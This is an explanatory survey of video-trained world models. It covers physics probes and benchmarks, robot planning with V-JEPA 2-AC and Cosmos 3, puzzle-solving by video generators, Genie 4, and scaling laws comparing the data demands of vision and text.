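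### Looking for physics inside the network

A model may contain information that its prediction error doesn't reflect. Researchers look for it by training a probe, a small classifier that uses the frozen model's internal vectors to label clips as possible or impossible.

*The Invisible Hand of Physics* (Esmati, Nath and colleagues, 2026) applied probes to three open generators with 1.3 to 2 billion parameters. The researchers ran the generation process backwards, from a finished clip to noise, and recorded the network's activity along the way. A probe on WAN, the smallest of the three, labelled 81.3 percent of single clips correctly on average across the first IntPhys benchmark and InfLevel. A probe on a V-JEPA 2 with about 300 million parameters scored 71.4 percent, and the larger V-JEPA 2 also did worse than all three generators. Probes on the VAE latents that the generators take as input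 scored 50 percent, so the relevant information must emerge from the generators' own processing. On *IntPhys 2*, the probes scored only about 55 to 68 percent.

Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, found a different ranking using more powerful probes that could compare moments within a clip. On *IntPhys 2*, they counted a set of four clips as correct only if both possible clips scored higher for plausibility than both impossible ones. Random scores would get one set in six right. VideoMAE, a pixel predictor with about 600 million parameters, got 73.9 percent of the sets right, V-JEPA 2 got 66.0 percent, and LTX-Video, a 13-billion-parameter generator, got 48.4 percent. The test had only 51 sets, and the V-JEPA 2 result varied by about 12 points between runs, so the order of the top two is unreliable.

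The two studies used different probes and obtained the generators' internal states in different ways, which may explain why their rankings conflict. Both show that a model trained to generate or reconstruct pixels can learn features that contain information about physical plausibility. However, a probe is trained on labelled examples of impossible events, and some of its accuracy may come from that training. Punzo and colleagues trained theirs on 604 clips from the same benchmark. Hristov and colleagues used a simple linear probe on V-JEPA 2 and got only 57.9 percent of single *IntPhys 2* clips right, so much of the information may be hard to extract. Even when a probe finds the information, the model may not use it to make predictions.

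### Predicting real experiments

The most direct test of a video generator is to have it continue footage of a real event. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025) introduced a benchmark of this kind, Physics-IQ, with 66 filmed experiments involving solid objects, liquids, heat, light and magnetism. In one, a ball rolls into a row of dominoes. Cameras recorded each experiment twice from three angles. The generator receives either the last frame before the event or the first three seconds of video, usually with a description of the set-up, and produces the next five seconds.

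A program then marks where the picture changes from one frame to the next, in the generated clip and in the real one. If these areas are $A$ and $B$, their overlap is

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

which is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they don't touch. Separate versions measure where the action happens, where and when it happens, and where and how strongly. A fourth measure compares the pixels directly. Since even real experiments never repeat exactly, the benchmark divides each overlap by the overlap between the two real recordings. A score of 100 therefore means that the generated clip is as close to the real event as a second attempt at the experiment would be.

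The first evaluation, in early 2025, found that physical accuracy was poor and largely unrelated to how realistic a video looked. None of the generators in it is current. Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, corrected the benchmark and tested six newer ones, which started from a single frame:

| Generator | Parameters | Overall score | Where | Where and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
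| Grok Imagine Video | undisclosed | 34.8 | 52.7 | 21.4 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 8.3 billion | 33.4 | 47.1 | 26.9 |
| Wan 2.2 | 14 billion | 32.2 | 51.1 | 20.5 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 16 billion | 29.1 | 40.4 | 22.0 |
| Sora 2 | undisclosed | 26.5 | 37.3 | 27.0 |
| P-Video | undisclosed | 25.3 | 38.6 | 16.4 |

Poor physics only partly explains these low scores, because more than a third of the original prompts were unclear. In one clip, a rubber duck sits on a table, and the correct continuation is that nothing happens. With the original prompt, Wan 2.2 added a hand that touched the duck, which breaks no law of physics but ruins the score. Better prompts alone raised Sora 2's score from 15.7 to 26.5, largely because they stopped it from moving the camera.

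Sora 2 also got worse after its release, scoring 40.6 with the original prompts in October 2025, 16.0 in December and 15.7 in April 2026. The October figure comes from a single run, but the other models' scores varied by only a point or two between runs, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop. A hosted model's score applies to the version running on the day of the test.

Starting from video instead of a single frame helps much more. On Physics-IQ, the largest *Cosmos 3* model, with 64 billion parameters, scored 43.8 from one image and 59.7 from video. When it made several attempts and kept the best, the scores rose to 48.9 and 63.4. These scores aren't directly comparable with those in the table because the prompts and scoring differ. The gain from video is consistent with the model using motion, since a still frame doesn't show how fast a ball is rolling. But video also shows that the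 camera isn't moving, which could explain some of the gain.

Physics-IQ gives a plausible continuation a lower score if it differs from the recording. *VideoPhy-2* (2025) avoids this by using no reference clip. It judges whether a generated video of an action follows its prompt and obeys physical common sense, and it found that generators fell well short on both. Those models date from early 2025, so the finding is mainly of historical interest, but it shows that their failures were not just an effect of comparing their pixels with a recording.

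*Apple-π* (2026), a newer benchmark, tests physical laws both singly and in combination. Generators did worse when one law had to take over from another, for example when an object's speed from falling determined what it did in a collision. They also did worse on real footage than on simulations. Unified models, which combine understanding with generation, scored higher than pure video generators on both. This hints that learning from language or from describing pictures can help a model predict a scene, although the models also differ in other ways.

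### The order and timing of events

Zohar and colleagues found that a model can often answer a question about a video from one frame. For example, if the frame shows a woman with a milk carton beside an open fridge, the model can infer what she took out.

*TempCompass* (2024) blocks this shortcut with conflicting videos, which have the same content but differ in one aspect of time, such as direction or speed. A clip of someone opening a door shows someone closing it when played backwards, so the objects in the picture give no clue to the answer. The eight video models tested did no better than the three image-only models. None of these models is current, and the result doesn't carry over to their successors, but it shows that a model can accept video as input and still gain almost nothing from it.

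Reversed clips are a good test only if the event has a direction. Milk never flows back into a carton, but a ball rolling across a table looks equally natural in both directions. Shuffling the frames, the control that Hwang and colleagues left for future work, is a broader test because it destroys speed and duration as well as order.

Bordes and colleagues also tested the language-based models on *IntPhys 2* with 10, 30, 60 and 120 frames per clip. Most did worse with more frames. Extra frames should make it easier to follow a hidden object, so these models apparently had trouble combining information across time. The people who took the test watched whole clips and got 96 percent right.

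Still images can also expose problems in models that predict features. Hristov and colleagues took 192 clips of physical interactions and replaced every frame in each short stretch with copies of a single frame. Although nothing moves in these frozen clips, the 300-million-parameter V-JEPA 2 usually had a higher error on them than on the originals. This shows that a low error can mean that a clip looks familiar rather than that its events were easy to predict. The model may still use motion, since frozen footage is probably unlike most of its training data.

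In the Physics-IQ table, all six generators scored higher on where things happen than on where and when they happen, and Wan 2.2 scored more than twice as high on the first. Matching both place and time is a stricter test, but the benchmark already allows for this by comparing each score with a second real recording. The generators therefore seem better at predicting which objects will move than when or how fast they will move. Sora 2 had the smallest gap and was the best of the six on timing, although it came fifth overall.

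### General rules or similar clips?

A generator that produces a convincing fall may have learned a general rule, such as that falling objects speed up at a constant rate, or it may be reproducing similar falls from its training data. It is hard to tell these apart with violation-of-expectation tests, because impossible events are also absent from the training footage. Even a model that only compared new clips with familiar ones would score a vanishing ball as surprising.

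The clearest way to tell whether a model has learned a physical rule or only imitates its training examples is to control the training data and test outside its range. If every ball in training moves at between one and four metres a second, a model that has learned the rule should also correctly generate the motion of a ball at six. Kang and colleagues ran this kind of test in *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model* (2024), training generators on simple simulated mechanics with exact control over each object's speed, size and mass. The models succeeded on new examples within the training range but failed outside it, and larger models did not solve the problem. Esmati and colleagues describe the generated clips as imitating the nearest training example, so an unusually fast ball would move at a speed closer to those in training.

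*What about gravity in video generation?* (2025) found similar evidence when it fine-tuned an open generator on simulated motion, then tested it with higher drops, faster throws and steeper ramps. The generator's error in acceleration nearly doubled. A second version received additional training that rewarded motion consistent with Newton's laws, and it did better on the unfamiliar scenes without having trained on any of them. The failure outside the training range is therefore at least partly due to the training objective. Training a model to imitate footage does little to favour constant acceleration over remembered falls, whereas the reward favours constant acceleration directly.

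Finished generators are harder to test in this way. *PhysWeep* (2026) prompts them for motion with particular physical values and checks whether the result matches the request or stays near a familiar case. The open generator LTX-Video produced only one clip good enough to measure in 110 attempts at a pendulum outside the usual range. When a model fails that often, researchers can't tell whether it is staying near a familiar case or just producing bad videos.

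Other evidence counts against the simplest version of the imitation theory. V-JEPA learned from natural footage, yet it recognised violations of physics in artificial scenes that looked quite unlike its training clips, so it must have learned something about objects that didn't depend on their exact appearance. Esmati and colleagues also found that probes could recover physical quantities, not just plausibility, from the internal activations of video generators. These generators represent more about motion than their output suggests, although they may not use that information when a scene is unfamiliar.

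The survey *World Models* (2026) concludes that generators capture statistical regularities without strictly enforcing physical laws. This conclusion fits the experiments well. The regularities hold for new objects and backgrounds, but there is little evidence that they extend to speeds or heights beyond those in the training data.

How much this matters for a frontier model depends on the range of its training data. A model trained on millions of hours of footage will rarely have to handle a higher fall or a faster throw than any in its data, so well-learned cases may be enough for most everyday scenes. They are less likely to be enough for unusual combinations of events, which are too numerous for any training set to contain, and *Apple-π* found generators weakest on combinations. Outsiders can't run the decisive test on a commercial generator because they don't know which speeds, heights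 and combinations its training footage contained.

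## Can a model plan and solve problems with what it learned from video?

A model that predicts how a clip will continue can't necessarily decide what to do. To plan, it has to compare the results of different actions, but footage shows only the result of the action someone took and seldom records exactly what that action was.

### Why watching is not acting

Yann LeCun defines a world model as something that lets an AI agent "predict the consequences of its own actions", according to ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026). A model trained on raw video learns to predict something else. If $x_t$ is the frame at time $t$ and $a$ is an action, the model estimates

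$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{\le t}) = \sum_a p(a \mid x_{\le t})\; p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{\le t}, a)$$

The first factor on the right is how likely the people in the footage are to take each action, and the second is what that action leads to. A planner needs the second factor alone, but raw footage shows only the two combined. In most videos, a hand that reaches for a cup lifts it, so the model will expect the cup to rise even if a robot is about to knock it over. Footage can also mislead a model about causes. If people open umbrellas just before heavy rain, the frames don't rule out that the umbrellas cause the rain.

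A model that only watches video can become good at predicting what people will do next. Assran and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2 on kitchen recordings by having it predict each action one second before it began. With 1 billion parameters and a small classifier trained for the task, the model included the right action in its five best guesses 39.7 percent of the time, averaged over the kinds of action. The best earlier model, with 8 billion parameters, reached 27.6 percent. This ability would help a robot that works beside people, but the robot would still have to learn how to move its own arm.

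Most systems therefore add a small amount of action-labelled data, which is footage paired with a record of what the robot, vehicle or person did. Nobody has to write these labels by hand. Assran and colleagues calculated each action as seven numbers describing the change in a robot gripper's position, orientation and opening between two frames. But this footage is much scarcer than ordinary video, because the robot has to record where its gripper is and someone usually has to operate it.

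*Cosmos 3* extends the idea to cars, moving cameras and people. For footage from a head-mounted camera, the action consists of head and wrist movements and fingertip positions. Action data makes up a quarter of the generator's mid-training mixture, and the model learns to use it in three ways. In forward dynamics, it predicts the video that an action will produce. In inverse dynamics, it infers the action from the video. As a policy, it chooses an action and generates it together with the expected video.

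Inverse dynamics might eventually reduce the shortage of labels, because a model that can infer actions could label ordinary footage. After further training on driving videos, the 16-billion-parameter version of Cosmos 3 recovered a car's path from six-second clips with an error of about 1 metre, compared with 9.3 metres for the better of two general-purpose systems. However, the training and test clips all came from NVIDIA's own driving data, and web footage is far more varied.

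### Planning by trial and error inside the model

The planner that Assran and colleagues built for a robot arm uses the cross-entropy method, a form of guided guessing. It starts with a camera picture of the current scene and a picture of the goal, such as a cup in its new place. The encoder turns both into features. The program then draws several hundred random actions, or sequences of actions, and the world model predicts the features that would result from each. The program scores each proposal by its distance from the goal:

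$$\mathcal{E}(a_{1:T}) = \lVert P(a_{1:T};\, s_k, z_k) - z_g \rVert_1$$

Here $P$ is the world model, $a_{1:T}$ is a sequence of $T$ actions, $s_k$ is the gripper's current state, and $z_k$ and $z_g$ are the features of the current picture and the goal picture. The program keeps the proposals with the lowest scores and draws new ones near them. After several rounds, the robot carries out only the first action of the resulting plan, takes a new picture and starts again.

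Suppose the gripper needs to move 6 cm to the right, and the program keeps the best two proposals in each round:

| Round | Proposed moves (cm) | Predicted distance from the goal (cm) | Average of the best two (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −8, −3, 2, 5, 9 | 14, 9, 4, 1, 3 | 7 |
| 2 | 5.5, 6.2, 7.8, 9.1 | 0.5, 0.2, 1.8, 3.1 | 5.85 |

The second round draws its proposals from around 7 cm, so it proposes no moves to the left. The real system measures distance between features, not in centimetres, but it narrows the search the same way.

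Replanning from a new picture after every action makes up for imprecise predictions. In one test, the correct move was 10 cm, but the model gave the best score to a move of about 5 cm in the same direction. An arm following a single plan would have stopped halfway, but because the robot replanned after each step, its arm came within 4 cm of the goal in all three reaching tasks the researchers plotted.

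Long plans are much harder because errors accumulate, as they do in long generated videos, and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. With ten options at each step, there are 100 possible two-step plans and a billion nine-step plans.

### Does raw video improve planning?

The clearest evidence that a model can plan with what it learned from video comes from Tong and colleagues, who used their 2.3-billion-parameter model to plan routes. They trained it on examples from robots that had driven around with a camera. Each example contained four frames, a movement and the view after the movement. Earlier work fed such movements to models through a special input, but Tong and colleagues wrote the distances and angles as text, so their model needed no new parts.

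To plan a route, the program sampled 120 candidate sequences of eight movements, and the model predicted where each would lead. The program ranked a sequence higher the more its final predicted frame looked like a picture of the destination. The researchers then measured how far the planned path was from the correct one.

The baseline was a model trained on 50 billion tokens of navigation data. Doubling that data moderately reduced the model's errors in predicting a robot's view. Adding 50 billion tokens of other material instead reduced them more, and raw video without captions or actions worked best. The model evidently learned things from ordinary footage that helped with these predictions, even though the footage came with no record of how the camera had moved.

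However, captioned images and plain text also helped more than the extra navigation data. So part of the benefit came from variety in general, as it did with questions about images, and the specialised model may have run short of fresh examples. If a frame takes 256 tokens, 100 billion tokens is about 390 million frames, or 3,600 hours of footage even at 30 frames a second, which is probably much more than the researchers had.

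Another experiment varied the share of navigation data while keeping the total at 200 billion tokens. Performance was competitive at 1 percent and improved very little beyond that. This fits the idea that general training supplies most of the ability and the action-labelled data mainly teaches the model what the commands mean. But 1 percent of 200 billion is 2 billion tokens, or nearly eight million frames, so the experiment doesn't show that a handful of recordings would be enough.

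The model also responded to commands unlike any in its navigation data, such as "get out of the shadow!" Tong and colleagues show sequences of eight generated frames in which the view moves as instructed. They selected these examples and give no success rate, so the examples show that the model can sometimes connect ordinary language with movement, but not how reliably.

### V-JEPA 2 on a robot arm

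Assran and colleagues tested planning on real robots. They froze the 1-billion-parameter V-JEPA 2 encoder, which had learned from more than a million hours of internet video. They then trained a new predictor of about 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of footage from Droid, a public collection of robot-arm recordings. The footage included failed attempts, and the researchers gave the model no labels showing which attempts had succeeded or what the operator was trying to do.

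The predictor learned to forecast the next frame's features from the earlier frames, the gripper's state and the action. In part of the training, it also made a second forecast from its first, as it must when planning.

The researchers ran the system, called V-JEPA 2-AC, in two laboratories that don't appear in Droid, using one ordinary camera and no further training. They compared it with Octo, a model that imitates recorded robot movements instead of searching for a plan. Octo had learned from more than a million robot recordings, and the researchers fine-tuned it on all of Droid. Each success rate below combines ten attempts in each laboratory:

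| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

V-JEPA 2-AC did much better on most tasks that involved an object, after training on far less robot data. But the two systems differ in design, training data and method of control, so the gap can't all be due to video. The navigation experiments are better evidence of video's effect because they changed the data and kept the model the same.

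The researchers also did part of the planning. For the pick-and-place tasks, they gave the system three pictures, showing the object in the gripper, near its destination and in place. The program switched from one picture to the next after a fixed number of steps. V-JEPA 2-AC therefore had to solve three short problems and didn't have to infer that it must grasp the cup before moving it. Assran and colleagues leave planning without such intermediate pictures to future work. They also had to try several camera positions by hand, because the model must infer from the picture which direction each command refers to, and the robot's base was often out of view.

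The study includes a direct comparison with a video generator, an early 7-billion-parameter Cosmos model that had learned from 20 million hours of video. The researchers fine-tuned it on Droid and planned with it in the same way, on the same graphics card:

| | Cosmos (7 billion) | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals per round | 80 | 800 |
| Time to choose one action | 4 minutes | 16 seconds |
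| Reach a position | 80% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 0% | 60% |
| Grasp a box | 20% | 20% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 0% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 0% | 50% |

A pick-and-place attempt allowed 18 actions, which would take more than an hour with Cosmos and about five minutes with V-JEPA 2-AC. Both systems ran ten rounds per action, but V-JEPA 2-AC considered ten times as many proposals, so it evaluated each one about 150 times faster. That speed is a strong practical reason to predict features when a planner has to try thousands of possibilities. The comparison is weaker evidence about how well the two models understood the scene, because Cosmos had fewer proposals to choose from. That version of Cosmos is also several generations old.

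### Cosmos 3 as a robot policy

Generators can avoid the compute-heavy search by working as policies. NVIDIA turned the 16-billion-parameter Cosmos 3 into a policy by training it further on Droid. The policy takes a text instruction and images from the robot's camera, then generates about two seconds of actions along with a video of the predicted result. It removes the noise in four steps instead of the 50 that Cosmos 3 normally uses for video, which makes it fast enough to control a robot.

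RoboLab, a simulation benchmark, tests policies on 120 tasks, each of which has a vague, a default and a specific instruction. All the policies below had trained on Droid. One version of Cosmos 3 had also gone through the mid-training with action data from cars, cameras, people and other robots. π0.5 is a robot model from the company Physical Intelligence, built on a vision-language model.

| Success on RoboLab | Vague instruction | Default | Specific |
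|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos 3 with action mid-training | 20.6% | 36.8% | 39.7% |
| Cosmos 3 without it | 16.7% | 28.1% | 30.2% |
| π0.5 | 15.2% | 28.0% | 28.1% |

Without the action mid-training, Cosmos 3 performed about as well as π0.5. A general video generator can therefore be as good a starting point for a robot policy as a model designed for robots, although some of Cosmos 3's knowledge came from the vision-language model it was built on. The mid-training added 8.7 points with default instructions and 9.5 with specific ones. The best policy still failed at most tasks, and with vague instructions it completed only 4.1 percent of the most complex ones.

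The policy also ranked first on RoboArena, where volunteers compare two policies on real robots without knowing which is which. At the end of May 2026 it had a rating of 1,870, ahead of Spirit v1.6 at 1,785. But its rating was based on only 20 comparisons and had a standard deviation of 122, larger than the gap between the two, so it was among the best policies at the time but not clearly the best. In June it also led MolmoSpaces, another simulation benchmark, with a success rate of 39.0 percent.

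Action mid-training can matter less when a developer has enough data for the target robot. On LIBERO-10, a set of simulated tasks with a robot new to the model, the version with mid-training succeeded in 24.6 percent of attempts after 500 training steps, while the version without it never succeeded. After 2,000 steps, the scores were 97.4 percent with mid-training and 95.2 percent without it, so it saved training time but hardly changed the final result. On RoboLab the difference persisted, perhaps because its tasks are more varied and less like the training data.

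Recordings of people may also help robots. NVIDIA trained one copy of Cosmos 3 on head-camera footage of people with their hands tracked, then on video from AgiBot, a humanoid robot. It trained another copy on the AgiBot video alone. The first copy predicted the robot's future video more accurately at every point measured, and later in training it led by 1.3 to 1.6 decibels on a standard measure of picture accuracy. This is promising because people are much easier to film than robots. But the first copy had more training in total, and picture accuracy doesn't show whether the model would help a robot complete tasks.

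### Solving puzzles by generating a video

Researchers can also test a video model's problem-solving without using robots. For example, they can give a video generator a picture of a maze and ask for a video of a dot moving to the exit. If the dot takes a valid route, the generator has solved the maze.

In September 2025, Wiedemer and colleagues tested Google's Veo 3 in this way. According to The Decoder's *Video AI models hit a reasoning ceiling*, the model could solve mazes, recognise symmetries and simulate physical relationships without training for any of these tasks. The researchers saw this as an early sign that video models could become a general foundation for machine vision, much as language models have for text. A generator can therefore acquire some problem-solving ability as a by-product of learning to make videos. That ability isn't necessarily reliable, and later tests found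 large gaps.

*A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026), the paper behind The Decoder's headline, tests generators on 100 kinds of synthetic puzzle, each with a correct answer that a program can check. In one puzzle, a dot has to collect a key in a maze and take it to the door of the same colour. Moving through the maze counts for 30 percent of the score, collecting the key for 35, reaching the right door for 25 and doing these in the right order for 10. A generator can therefore earn partial credit on puzzles it fails, so a score of 0.5 doesn't mean it solved half of them.

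| | Parameters | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| People | – | 0.974 |
| Sora 2 | undisclosed | 0.546 |
| Veo 3.1 | undisclosed | 0.480 |
| Runway Gen-4 Turbo | undisclosed | 0.403 |
| Wan 2.2 | 14 billion | 0.371 |
| CogVideoX 1.5 | 5 billion | 0.273 |

The researchers then trained Wan 2.2 on up to 500,000 examples of 100 kinds of puzzle. Half of the test puzzles were of these kinds, with new details, and the other half were of kinds the model had never trained on:

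| Training examples | Familiar kinds | New kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.412 | 0.329 |
| 100,000 | 0.701 | 0.545 |
| 200,000 | 0.767 | 0.611 |
| 300,000 | 0.763 | 0.601 |
| 400,000 | 0.771 | 0.593 |
| 500,000 | 0.760 | 0.610 |

Training raised scores a great deal, even on new kinds of puzzle, where Wan 2.2 passed Sora 2's score of 0.523. But after 200,000 examples, more data made no real difference, and people scored 0.96 or higher on both halves of the test. The researchers conclude that current generators have fundamental limits that more data alone can't overcome.

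The experiment shows only that performance levelled off with these examples and this training method. The researchers added more examples but not more kinds of puzzle, and a model that has seen thousands of key-and-door mazes may have little to learn from another thousand. They also used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains only a small set of added ones, and that small set may have reached its own limit. A second generator, LTX-2.3, levelled off in the same way, so the plateau isn't unique to Wan 2.2, but it was trained on the same examples with the same method. The study didn't test whether a larger generator, full retraining or more ordinary video would improve performance beyond that plateau. The generators it tested date from early 2026 or before and don't include Gemini Omni.

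Some failures had little to do with reasoning. When Sora 2 had to delete one symbol from a picture, it deleted the symbol and then rearranged the others. Generators learn from footage in which things move, so they tend to add movement even when a puzzle requires everything else to stay still. Training Wan 2.2 on puzzles reduced this tendency. On a general benchmark, its videos kept their overall quality, but their motion score fell from 0.53 to 0.41. Part of the improvement on puzzles probably came from learning to keep the rest of the scene still.

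A correct video may also misrepresent how the model found the answer. In one task, the generator had to find the piece that fits a gap by trying the candidates in order. Wan 2.2 sometimes showed what looked like trial and error and placed the right piece, but it didn't follow the required procedure. *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* cites later analysis of the trained model, which suggests that the model selects its answer during denoising. The early steps contain several possible solutions at once, and later steps eliminate all but one. If so, the events on screen don't appear in the order the model worked them out.

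These puzzles have exact rules, so a language model that can write code could solve many of them with a short program. The puzzles are useful for studying what generators learn, but developers have little reason to replace language models with generators for this kind of work. Video prediction has a clearer advantage when nobody can write down the rules, as when a gripper closes on a soft or oddly shaped object.

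### Interactive worlds

Google announced its newest world model, Genie 4, on 28 October 2026 (Gangwar, *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*, 2026). It is Google's first real-time world model to generate sound. A user describes a scene or supplies a picture, then moves the camera and changes events while the model is generating. According to Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*, Gemini Omni makes the scene look and behave realistically, while other Gemini models help keep it coherent.

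The examples include colliding objects, flowing water and people moving naturally. They show that a generator can respond to a user in real time and keep a scene recognisable while the camera moves through it. Google DeepMind says that details and objects can drift or change, especially in longer sessions, and that the model supports only about a minute of continuous interaction. Interactions between several independent characters also remain difficult.

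Gemini 4 Argon writes a detailed plan for a robot's task, and Genie 4 receives the steps as captions while it generates the scene. Google DeepMind says this opens up "an infinite playground for robotics simulations". But a simulation is useful for testing a plan only if bad plans fail in it, and Genie 4 may simply follow the captions and show a successful grasp where a real gripper would have slipped. V-JEPA 2-AC, by contrast, receives the gripper's movement and has to predict whether the object moves with it.

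Google DeepMind doesn't report how often Genie 4's outcomes match those of a real robot given the same commands, or whether an agent trained inside Genie 4 performs better outside it. The lab presents training agents as a future application. Independent researchers can now begin to investigate some of these questions, because Genie 4 is available through Google's API and to eligible subscribers.

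Other developers have measured whether the view moves as instructed, which is at least one part of the problem. *Cosmos 3* reports a test on 100 five-second clips in which each model received a picture and a camera path. Another program then estimated the path from the generated video. The error was 0.99 metres for the 64-billion-parameter Cosmos 3, 1.39 for HY-World 1.5 and 2.88 for Lingbot-World. NVIDIA chose the clips and had trained its own model further for camera control, so the ranking may favour Cosmos 3. The test also covers only camera movement, so a model could follow the path perfectly and still be wrong about what happens when a robot touches something.

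## How much video does a model need, and how much is there?

How much footage a model needs depends on what it has to learn. V-JEPA did well on the first IntPhys benchmark after training on 128 hours of tutorial videos. The 1.7-billion-parameter model that Hwang and colleagues mid-trained on raw video improved little after about 47,000 hours. A frontier model is far larger than either and would have to learn from a much wider range of footage. Researchers estimate how much it would need by training many small models and extrapolating with a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates a model's loss to its size, data and computation.

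### Fitting a scaling law

Researchers count training computation in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations, and estimate it as

$$C = 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters active for each token and $D$ is the number of training tokens. A fixed budget can pay for a large model trained on few tokens or a small model trained on many. A very small model soon runs out of capacity, and a very large one gets too few tokens to learn from, so the lowest loss lies somewhere in between.

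Tong and colleagues looked for that point by training models of different sizes on the same budget. Suppose the budget is $6 \times 10^{20}$ FLOPs and four language models reach these invented losses:

| Parameters | Tokens | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 200 billion | 2.71 |
| 1 billion | 100 billion | 2.65 |
| 2 billion | 50 billion | 2.67 |
| 4 billion | 25 billion | 2.77 |

Plotted against the logarithm of model size, these losses lie on a parabola whose lowest point is at about 1.2 billion parameters and 84 billion tokens. The researchers repeat the procedure at other budgets and plot the best sizes on logarithmic axes, where they fall close to a straight line. The slope of that line gives the exponent $a$ in

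$$N_{\text{opt}} \propto C^{a}, \qquad D_{\text{opt}} \propto C^{b}, \qquad a + b = 1$$

For language, Tong and colleagues found that $a$ is about 0.47 and $b$ about 0.53. With ten times the budget, the best model in the example would have 3.5 billion parameters and train on 285 billion tokens. For vision, they found 0.37 and 0.63. From the same starting point, the best model with ten times the budget would have only 2.8 billion parameters but train on about 360 billion tokens.

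### Why the gap widens in a shared model

The difference between 0.53 and 0.63 looks small. If a developer trained one model on text and another on images, with equal budgets, 10,000 times more computation would raise the ratio of visual data to text only 2.5 times. A unified model has a bigger problem because text and vision have to share one model size. Combining the two power laws gives the best amount of data for a given size:

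$$D_{\text{opt}} \propto N^{b/a}$$

The exponent $b/a$ is 1.13 for language and 1.70 for vision, so the ratio of vision data to language data that a model needs grows as $N^{0.57}$. Going from 1 billion to 100 billion parameters multiplies that ratio by $100^{0.57}$, or about 14. Going from 1 billion to 1 trillion multiplies it by about 51.

These figures describe how much the ratio of visual to text tokens grows from its value at 1 billion parameters. A trillion-parameter model would need 51 visual tokens for each text token only if a 1-billion-parameter model needed equal amounts of both.

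Tong and colleagues conclude that developers of large unified models must either train on too little visual data or keep training on text past the most efficient point. They note that developers often train recent language models well past that point already, which makes sense for a company that wants a smaller model that is cheaper to run.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

The largest budget in these experiments was about $10^{21}$ FLOPs. If the best model size for vision grows as $C^{0.37}$, where $C$ is compute, then making the best size a thousand times larger takes about 130 million times more compute. The 51-fold figure assumes that a straight line fitted to small runs continues across that whole range.

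It is also very sensitive to the exponent. If the language exponent stays at 0.53, small changes in the vision exponent have large effects:

| Data exponent for vision | Rise in relative demand at 100 billion parameters | At 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 6 times | 13 times |
| 0.63 (reported) | 14 times | 51 times |
| 0.66 | 42 times | about 280 times |

An error of 0.03 would not be surprising, so the direction of the gap is more credible than its size. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, 2025) re-estimated its data exponent from 100 random resamples of its training runs and got a standard deviation of 0.058. That study had a different design, so its figure is only a rough guide to the uncertainty in Tong and colleagues' result.

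Another problem is that Tong and colleagues measured the vision loss on CC12M, a dataset of captioned still images. Successive frames of a video share most of their content, so a video token probably adds less information than a token from a new photograph, and a model might need more video tokens. But earlier frames make the next one easier to predict. The still-image result doesn't show which effect is stronger.

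A lower loss also doesn't necessarily make a model more useful, since some of the extra data may help it predict details that matter little for answering questions or planning.

### Two studies that found almost no gap

Shukor and colleagues, at Apple and Sorbonne University, trained 457 models on text and still images, most of them with 0.3 to 4 billion active parameters. They fitted all the runs to a single formula:

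$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is the loss that scaling cannot remove, and the other two terms shrink as the model and its data grow. Minimising the loss for a fixed budget gives a data exponent of $b = \alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. If the loss falls quickly with model size, a modest increase in size is enough, and more of the budget should go to data.

For plain text, $\alpha$ was 0.308 and $\beta$ was 0.338, so $b$ was 0.477. For image captions, $b$ was almost the same, at 0.479. The fit excluded models with 8 billion parameters, and the formula predicted their losses with an average error of about 0.6 percent.

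The most likely reason for the different result is that these models received images but produced only text, while Tong and colleagues' model also had to generate image features. Learning to predict images may therefore need much more data than learning to describe them. If the same is true of video, a model that only answers questions about clips would need far less footage than one that generates them.

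The July 2026 study by Wu and colleagues also counted the loss only on text. Their models were mixtures of experts with up to 3 billion active parameters. The data exponent was about 0.35 for plain text. For text accompanied by images, it rose from 0.314 to 0.378 as the researchers increased the multimodal data from one to three tokens for every ten text tokens. The need for data therefore grew somewhat as images were added, but the exponent stayed close to the one for plain text.

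| Study and type of model | Loss covers | Data exponent, text | Data exponent, visual data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues, dense | text and images | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Tong and colleagues, mixture of experts | text and images | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Shukor and colleagues, dense | text only | 0.477 | 0.479 |
| Wu and colleagues, mixture of experts | text only | about 0.35 | 0.314 to 0.378 |

The text exponents alone range from 0.35 to 0.59, a wider spread than the gap between text and vision in any of the studies. Part of the spread comes from the estimation method. In their later experiment with blank image tokens, Wu and colleagues estimated the text exponent in two ways from the same training runs and got 0.35 and 0.42. Comparisons within a study are therefore more informative than comparisons between studies. For example, replacing the images with blanks changed the text exponent by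 only 0.004, so the content of the images had almost no effect on how much text the models needed.

### What a mixture of experts changes

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, so adding parameters increases the computation per token. In a mixture of experts, a small network called a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, or experts. Tong and colleagues kept 16 experts active per token and increased the total number from 32 to 1,008. The active parameters stayed at about 1.5 billion while the total rose from 2.3 billion to 51.5 billion, and both text prediction and image generation improved steadily.

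In their scaling experiments, each model had 16 times as many experts as it used for any one token. The data exponent for language rose from 0.53 to 0.59, while the vision exponent rose only from 0.63 to 0.64. With these exponents, the earlier calculation implies that relative demand for visual data would grow about 5-fold by 100 billion active parameters, instead of 14-fold, and about 10-fold by 1 trillion, instead of 51-fold.

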